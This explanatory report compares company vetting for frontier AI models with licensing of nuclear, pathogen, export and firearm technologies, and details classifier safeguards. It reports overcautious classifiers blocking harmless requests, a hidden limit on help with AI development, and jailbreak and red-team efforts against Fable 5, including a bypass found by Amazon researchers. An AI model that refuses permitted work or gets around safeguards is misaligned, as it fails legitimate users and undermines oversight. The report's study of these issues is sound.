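# Licensed Access to Frontier AI: How Vetting for Powerful Models Compares with the Control of Nuclear, Biological and Other Dual-Use Technologies

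## What a licence is, and how access to AI worked before 2026

Licensed access to frontier AI means controlling who may use the most powerful AI models, much as governments control who may run a reactor or deal in guns. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Until 2026 almost anyone with a payment card could use the best models on sale. On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. The public could buy Claude Fable 5, which passes many requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those restrictions lifted, at the same price but only to a small group of vetted organisations.

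That permission may work like a licence, although no statute created one for Mythos 5. Control that works like licensing where no law establishes a licence is known as de facto licensing. The natural comparison is with older controls on dual-use technologies, which have both legitimate and harmful uses.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds to requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A safety classifier is a program that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those in restricted fields. It protects a model only while the company runs it, because anyone running their own copy can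 leave the classifier out.

### What counts as a licence

A licence is official permission to do something otherwise forbidden. It comes with conditions and can be withdrawn. In the 1670s an English court heard *Thomas v Sorrell*, a dispute over a man who had allegedly sold wine without paying for the licence required by statute. Chief Justice Vaughan held that a licence transfers no property and "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". An act must therefore be forbidden before a licence can permit it.

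A licence differs from a sale because it gives permission without transferring ownership. A driving licence, for example, lets someone drive but doesn't give them a car. Private parties can also grant licences, as when a landowner lets a neighbour cross a field or a software company licenses its programs. In this private sense every paying AI user already has a licence, which is why the definition includes the word "official". The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, similarly defines a licence to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission", but only if a federal agency grants them. A company's permission falls outside that definition, however strict its vetting.

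Registration is harder to define because official usage is inconsistent. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) treats registration as compulsory for workers before they practise. LERA, a US association for the study of labour relations, treats only licensing as compulsory, with fines or prison for people who practise without it. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, a registered nurse in the state holds a licence. The practical test is whether the authority can refuse. A licence applicant has to wait for the authority's decision, while someone who only registers can go ahead after telling the state who they are and what they are doing.

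Terms of service are a contract. A customer who breaks them may lose the account and perhaps face a civil claim, but doing so is not in itself a crime. The customer can usually switch to a competitor.

A product safety approval is closer to a licence, and often is one, but it mostly concerns the product rather than the buyer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models for approving frontier AI, with developers making a safety case before they start development. Approval can also be combined with control of use. A regulator approves a medicine for sale, but a patient may still need a prescription from a licensed doctor.

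### Making, releasing and using a model

A government could require a licence to make a model, to release it or to use it. Most early proposals concerned making and releasing. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketches how separate licences could cover assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith starts with the hardware because a rule that applied only at deployment would come too late if a rival state had already stolen the model from a badly secured computing cluster.

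This approach treats users mainly as something the developer has to manage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes a scheme in which the results of risk tests determine how a developer may deploy a model. If the tests reveal severe risks but also some safe uses, the safeguards may include know-your-customer checks, a banking practice in which a firm verifies a customer's identity and background. The paper's example is an assistant that can help generate new vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which forms of a pathogen would escape the immunity vaccines give. If the developer cannot reduce severe risks with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model at all.

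*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) proposes a plan that focuses on the user. People could use deliberately limited models anonymously. Stronger models would require registration and a record of use, and frontier models would go to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, with full logging. This is much closer to a licence for use, and it appeared after companies had begun vetting users themselves.

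Licensing the development or release of frontier models burdens a small number of rich companies. Licensing their use could burden every hospital, university and small security firm that wants the strongest version, and the authority would have to judge far more applicants.

### The seven parts of a licensing regime

Licensing regimes differ a great deal in detail, but a complete one has seven working parts. Driving is a familiar example.

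| Part | What it settles | In the case of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled thing | What people may not do without permission | Driving a motor vehicle on public roads |
| Threshold | Where control begins or tightens | A bicycle needs no licence; a heavy lorry needs a special one |
| Check on applicants | Who qualifies | Age, eyesight and a driving test |
| Conditions | What the holder must do or avoid | Wearing glasses at the wheel |
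| Supervision | How the authority learns of breaches | Police patrols and speed cameras |
| Withdrawal with appeal | How permission ends, and how the holder can contest that | Suspension, which the driver can challenge |
| Penalty for acting without permission | What happens to people who bypass the system | A fine or, in serious cases, prison |

A private company can do much of what a licensing body does on its own authority. It can decide which abilities to restrict, check applicants, set conditions, watch for misuse and close accounts. But it cannot fine or imprison someone for using a comparable model from another supplier, so an applicant it turns away is free to look elsewhere, and its restrictions are effective only to the extent that its models are ahead of its competitors'.

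Withdrawal also works differently when the state does it. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, a US agency must normally give a licence holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it before starting proceedings to withdraw the licence. The exceptions are wide, since the agency can skip this step if the breach was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. For explosives licences, *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of the US firearms and explosives agency (ATF), gives the holder 15 days to respond. A licence holder therefore normally has a legal right to an explanation, whereas an AI customer has whatever the contract provides.

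There is a reasonable case that a full licensing system is too much for AI. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards, which could take months or years to establish, and that the burden could fall hardest on smaller organisations and concentrate the market. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the same worries apply to registration and auditing, so they concern the burden and design of regulation as much as licensing itself.

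### Four regimes for comparison

**Nuclear materials and reactors.** In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors. It and many state governments also license the civilian use of radioactive material. Internationally, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, but it does not license reactors. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that proposals for AI have used both agencies as models.

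**Dangerous pathogens.** The Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run jointly, covers laboratories that hold listed viruses, bacteria and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The legal term for its approval is "registration", but this is in substance a licence because the government can refuse or revoke it.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technical knowledge, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department controls most weapons exports. Many ordinary exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one can depend on the destination and the customer as well as the item.

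**Firearms.** ATF licenses businesses that make, import or deal in guns. An ordinary buyer needs no federal licence, but a licensed dealer must normally arrange a background check before handing over a gun, and some states also require buyers to have a permit.

### How access to AI worked from 2019 to 2025

AI companies were withholding models well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not publish the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abusive text on a large scale. It published a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the full size.

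In May OpenAI called this approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions step by step and study the effects after each one. It released a version with 345 million weights to everyone and shared the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security research. Other groups held back models too. According to OpenAI's timeline, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did not release the large versions of GROVER, a similar model.

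OpenAI published the weights of the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But readers in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The lack of such evidence is only a weak sign that the caution was unnecessary, since the public did not have the full model during those months and OpenAI admitted it could not see every threat.

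Staged release looks like an early form of the 2026 schemes because it had a threshold and a selected group of early users. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes this link and treats the restrictions on Mythos as consolidating an existing practice. That seems right about the thinking behind them, but the mechanism was different. Staged release only delayed public access. GPT-2's partners got early access to a model that everyone would soon be able to download, and OpenAI could not withdraw it from anyone after publication. OpenAI also said openly that others could reproduce the work in the meantime.

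The next arrangement gave companies much more control. From 2020 OpenAI offered its strongest models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. ChatGPT added access through a simple website in November 2022. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described how this worked by the time of GPT-4. He said the company shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft, partly to protect its intellectual property. Its usage policies banned activities such as fraud and writing malware. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for violations, and OpenAI could then warn the user or take enforcement action.

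So by 2023 AI companies already set conditions on access, supervised use and could withdraw access, but they mostly did not check applicants. A subscriber to ChatGPT Plus could use GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, without showing any professional need for it. Open-weight models were controlled even less. Meta had released its Llama models for download, and Klyman and Piliero point out that further training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

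Altman brought licensing into the political mainstream. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to propose specific reforms in plain English. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping, before deployment, and independent auditors would check compliance. Altman told another senator that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems, not existing models. Altman's written testimony was looser, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements" for development and release.

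Of the seven parts, Altman's spoken proposal included a controlled thing, a threshold, conditions, supervision and withdrawal. He did not spell out a way to appeal or a penalty for companies that went ahead without permission. OpenAI or one of its competitors would have held the licence, and the plan did not require ChatGPT users to apply for anything.

Among the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, favoured a safety review like the one for new medicines, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then included licensing in a bipartisan framework. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a developer's licence would have depended on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting, and regulators would have had the power to audit applicants.

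Congress did not enact it, and Altman's position changed. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In June 2026 he was lobbying Congress to fund more government testing of models without giving the testers a veto, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Three months later, in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he said of the 2023 hearing, "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something."

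## How AI companies vet users for their most capable models

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built formal trusted access programmes to check who wants to use their most powerful models and why. Vetted users get abilities that the companies withhold from ordinary accounts. Both companies concentrated on cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A defender may have to write an exploit to find out whether a vulnerability is serious. A criminal's request for the same exploit can look identical, so the companies assess the user as well as the request.

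### Why defenders get more than everyone else

These schemes are based on differential access, which means that a company controls who can use a model with strong hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Refusing everyone doesn't achieve this, because attackers can use open-weight models slightly behind the frontier, steal a better one or, if they work for a powerful state, build their own. Defenders who follow the rules would then face AI-assisted attacks without comparable help.

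How far a company should restrict a model depends first on what the model can do. If open-weight models already match it, the company risks little by promoting it to every defender. More dangerous models call for managed access, in which the company checks users and controls which functions each one can use. The strictest approach, denying access by default and making exceptions for a select few, suits models that could give an ordinary criminal the attacking power of a state.

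The company should then choose which defenders get access by considering how safely each organisation could handle the model and how much other people depend on that organisation. A firm whose software runs on millions of computers is a strong candidate, because it has security staff and every flaw it fixes protects its customers. A small hospital's patients depend heavily on it, but it may have nobody who can run the model. The hospital may benefit more from a security supplier using the model on its behalf than from having its own account.

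The choice also depends on the company's goal. A company that wants to reduce flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, would favour the people who maintain that code and the researchers who test it. If it wants to prepare for attacks on the electricity supply, it would favour grid operators and the firms that protect them.

Differential access has drawbacks even when it works. Vetting is slow and complicated, and giving access to only a few defenders leaves most organisations waiting. Defenders may also use their head start to find thousands of flaws, but this makes systems safer only if they can fix them before attackers have a similar model.

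### Getting into OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it set out to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported that the expansion centred on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for defensive work and made to refuse fewer requests. The model could, for example, help an analyst work out what a suspicious program does without its source code. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

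Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18 with an eligible paid plan. OpenAI first requires them to turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and emailed sign-in codes, and to register two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device holding a cryptographic secret that never leaves it. They then save a set of recovery keys, sign in again and go through an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this consists of a government ID check and know-your-customer checks, which OpenAI runs through the verification company Persona, plus signals such as the state of the applicant's device. Applicants then choose which security key to use for Daybreak and wait for the result.

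Completing every step does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also weighs the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last consideration comes from differential access and has no equivalent in a driving test, which does not assess whether other people would benefit from the applicant having a licence.

Once OpenAI has vetted a user, their account is worth stealing, because a thief who tricked them into revealing their password would also get their access to the model. The hardware key makes this much harder, but it doesn't stop a vetted user from misusing the model.

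Existing individual members had to adopt the key or lose their access. Biometric Update reported a deadline of 1 September 2026, while OpenAI's current instructions give 1 October. A member who doesn't comply drops back to ordinary access but keeps their ChatGPT account and old conversations. A member who adds a key later has to repeat the identity check and apply again to regain access.

A company applying for access fills in a form with its details, a main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its plans for the model. The person who submits the form then shows government ID and supplies basic business information. OpenAI may also ask about the company's security capabilities and intended tasks. Even a large commercial contract doesn't guarantee admission.

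The company must also accept an addendum to its contract with OpenAI. The addendum is reproduced in English in the Lithuanian version of the form, OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*. The company promises that its answers are true and that it will report changes. Only its own staff may use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. If a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. OpenAI can suspend or end the access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Governments have their own version of the addendum, under which contractors may use the access only for the approved government work.

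A penetration test is authorised when a system's owner has given a security expert permission to try to break in. Without that permission, the same work is an attack. OpenAI can check a customer's passport, but it relies largely on the customer's promise that they have the owner's permission.

Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking whether a fix works. It covers models including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Blue members still have the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Red is for approved organisations and also covers penetration testing and exploit development. Its members get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. The GPT-5.5 version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* was divided similarly, offering most defenders GPT-5.5 with more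 precise safeguards and reserving GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised attacks.

Even after approval, Daybreak is normally off until the user switches it on, so a vetted analyst who asks for help with a spreadsheet still gets the ordinary safeguards.

### Anthropic's invited partners

Anthropic started with a much shorter list. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

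Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities unknown to the developers. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted the people responsible for important software to fix such flaws before models with similar abilities spread. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public.

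On 2 June, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, on top of the original 50 or so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The expansion covered more than 15 countries and included sectors such as healthcare and energy. SiliconANGLE cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. The new members had to meet security requirements before they could use the model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

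Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was not moving to a general release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had robust enough safeguards. These would have to prevent misuse without blocking helpful work, which is difficult when the two look so similar.

In August Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code without giving them direct access to the model. Customers received a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access carries the most risk, because a user can try to steer the model towards harm. The company was also working with security suppliers to build Mythos into their products. A small hospital could benefit from such a product without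 being vetted, because Anthropic has to trust the supplier rather than the hospital.

### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic launched the Cyber Verification Program in mid-April, and anyone who thinks they qualify can apply. At first it loosened safeguards only on less powerful models in the Opus and Sonnet families. Approval could be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes its writer running into Claude's safeguards in the morning and having Anthropic's approval by the afternoon.

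On 6 October Anthropic extended the programme to Mythos models and divided it into three tiers. Glasswing's members were to move into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules, which cover Mythos 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
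| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

An individual needs a paid plan and a physical photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work. Organisations must also confirm that they protect their accounts properly, and from 15 December Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

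Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A red team simulates attacks to test an organisation's defences. An in-house team must prove that its employer runs a serious security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves tests in advance. It also needs evidence of competence, such as a recognised certificate or published research. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can instead show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. All three kinds of applicant must run background checks on staff and control the devices they use.

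Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. The applicant has to show that it has permission to attack systems such as power grids and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let it do. Running such a system isn't enough on its own to qualify.

Some activity remains forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and flooding a service with traffic to knock it offline. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service it offers. OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to internal use.

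Anthropic's published criteria do not name eligible or excluded countries. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the company considers the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that the capabilities could end up elsewhere, and the risk that someone could force the applicant to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

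Nationality has still affected access. Glasswing had spread to more than 15 countries by June, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations at its launch on 1 September. US export controls had interrupted access to the previous version. Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it was coordinating with the government to add more domestic and foreign partners. OpenAI's programme is also unavailable in some regions.

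### Vetting for biology

Permission in one field does not carry over to another. A security researcher in the Cyber Verification Program still faces Anthropic's ordinary biology safeguards. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Life scientists outside that program can use the public Fable 5.1, but it passes their research questions to the weaker Opus models.

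Researchers who can't get access to these models lose a valuable tool. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many medicines. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10–15% for typical work in the field. Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists*, published on 27 August, that it had enrolled the first participants in the programme, which it developed with the US government. Life scientists can now apply to use the latest version of the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

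OpenAI gives trusted access to individuals for cybersecurity but only to organisations for biology. Its application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The institution must also have someone responsible for monitoring threats from its own staff, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. Being stricter for biology is reasonable, since bug hunters often work alone while biological research usually needs a laboratory that already has safety procedures.

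The scheme gives access to OpenAI's general models. GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model, has a separate application. The scheme is broader than OpenAI's older *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which was for select institutions with service agreements with the company.

### Broad verification and narrow invitation

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic differed on how widely to share access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argued that strong cyber abilities should reach defenders of every size, with more access for those who give more reason to trust them. OpenAI named 17 organisations that had signed up, and it committed $10 million in credits to smaller security firms and researchers. Anthropic had about 50 participants in April and about 200 by June.

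OpenAI's larger figures, thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, were a target, not a count of users admitted. Admission figures also don't show how often either company rejects applicants, so they are weak evidence of how strict the vetting is. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks appeared on both companies' early lists.

Comparing how many users each company admitted exaggerates the contrast because the companies were sharing different things. Anthropic was giving its partners a new model that it considered too dangerous to release, while OpenAI was offering a specially adapted version of an existing model. AppSec Santa reported that OpenAI also restricted access, limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, and quoted TechCrunch as saying in a headline that OpenAI did so "after dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos".

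By December the companies had partly reversed positions on access for independent researchers. An independent researcher who passes Anthropic's checks can use Mythos 5.2, its most capable cybersecurity model, for defensive work on an ordinary paid plan. At OpenAI the same researcher can get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, and cannot apply for the specialised cyber models. Anthropic's narrow initial access looks more like a temporary measure while it built safeguards and a system for checking people than a settled policy of exclusion.

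Both approaches give the companies unusual influence over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. When Anthropic or OpenAI approves one firm before its rival, it gives that firm a commercial advantage, even if its judgement about safety is sound.

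### How close this comes to a licence

These programmes have most of the elements of a licensing regime, including thresholds, marked by the tiers, and supervision. Anthropic, for example, normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

AI companies can easily withdraw access, and users find it hard to contest the decision. Anthropic can narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed access from a group of Blue members because of a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised, but the members had to reapply under the current requirements with no guarantee of getting their access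 back. A US agency would normally have to warn licence holders before withdrawing their licences.

The programmes also carry no penalty for working without a company's approval. A researcher whom both companies turn down can legally download an open-weight model and use it to test their own systems. Hacking is a crime whether or not a company has approved the user. Specialized Access comes closest to a licence because the US government takes part in the review, but members still get access through a contract with Anthropic.

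## How one model is served with different abilities to different users

The public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but they differ in the safety classifiers that Anthropic applies to it.

### One request through Fable 5

Suppose a programmer asked Fable 5, at its launch in June 2026, to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. A classifier would flag the request as offensive hacking and stop Fable from answering. The request would then go to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and the programmer would see a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it might help or refuse. Classifiers also check what Fable writes and can cut off an answer even if the question looked harmless.

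An approved security firm could send the same request to Mythos 5 and get an answer from the full model, because Mythos ran without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones. It can turn each safeguard on or off separately for each group of users.

At launch, the classifiers covered hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

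That average hides large differences between users. Someone drafting contracts might never trigger a classifier, while a biologist would trigger one constantly. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models, at first without telling users. After open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." The secrecy mattered because users who don't know about a restriction may mistake a poor answer for the model's best and see no reason to complain or try another supplier.

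### Harmless requests

Most of the requests that a very accurate classifier flags can still be harmless. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier that caught 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

Anthropic deliberately accepted even more false alarms by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch.

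Users immediately noticed that the safeguards also diverted harmless requests. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". On launch day, Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

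In June the US government restricted both models after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but at first it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Developers told the IT news site it-daily, in *False Positives*, that words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project's files could trigger a switch to Opus. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust. In one case the system switched to Opus when asked to look for unused lines of code.

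The diversions also made it hard to tell how good Fable 5 was. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, they cut its accuracy from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5 without the classifiers would measure a model that the public cannot use.

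In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what Fable 5's biology classifier should block, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related diversions to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or study for a biology course, and could give doctors more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

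### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept the same design when it launched both 5.2 models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Mythos lacks Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Mythos's safeguards "more permissive", which is more precise because some uses remain forbidden even to vetted users.

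Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for Fable. Offensive hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5 receives research questions in sensitive areas of biology and a narrow set of requests about building frontier language models. The system blocks outright any attempt to extract Fable's hidden reasoning, which would help someone copy the model's abilities.

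The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to make repeated probing of the safeguards more expensive. It charges only in the fields where the classifiers make the fewest mistakes, which as of September were biology, distillation and building language models. It doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests, and it tells users to expect frequent switches even during routine security work.

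### Why Anthropic does not promise perfect safeguards

A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and users can get past them with unusual wording. In biology, even an honest description of the work may not show whether it is harmless. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and someone developing a weapon can claim to be doing the same thing.

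Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Its classifier also blocks some behaviour just in case. This safety margin helps because many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, which may fall within the margin. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

The early test results were good but not conclusive. Outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another partner tried 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Resistance to known techniques is weak evidence that the safeguards would withstand a patient, well-funded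 attacker.

Some jailbreaks matter much more than others, so Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

### Building the separation into training

Classifiers are meant to block access to a model's dangerous abilities, but those abilities remain in the model. A developer could instead train a separate model for each group of users, leaving out texts that teach subjects restricted for that group. Someone who gets past such a model's safeguards gains much less. But training a frontier model several times is prohibitively expensive.

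*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to get a similar result from one round of training. Researchers at the technology company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere published it in July. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer for every restricted field, alongside the core that handles everything else.

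The developer labels the training texts by field. Training on general text adjusts the weights of the shared core. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module process the text together. This always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge specific to virology collects mostly in the module. GRAM also switches on a random module during some of the general training so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

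Each layer adds the core's output to the output of whichever modules are on. The company can therefore leave the virology module on for an approved laboratory and off for everyone else. With four modules, it can serve a single model in 16 versions.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted text in a given field and compared the result with that of an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model did as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it did as well as the ordinary model had halfway through training. Ideally, a model would score about 1 in permitted fields and close to 0 in withheld ones.

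The researchers began with two million simple children's stories and treated four of the 48 topics as restricted. GRAM scored 0.95 on permitted topics, almost the same as the 0.96 for separately trained models. When only stories about alien encounters were permitted, GRAM's score on stories about deadlines fell to 0.61. Withholding a topic made the model worse at it but did not remove the ability entirely, partly because the stories share much of their language.

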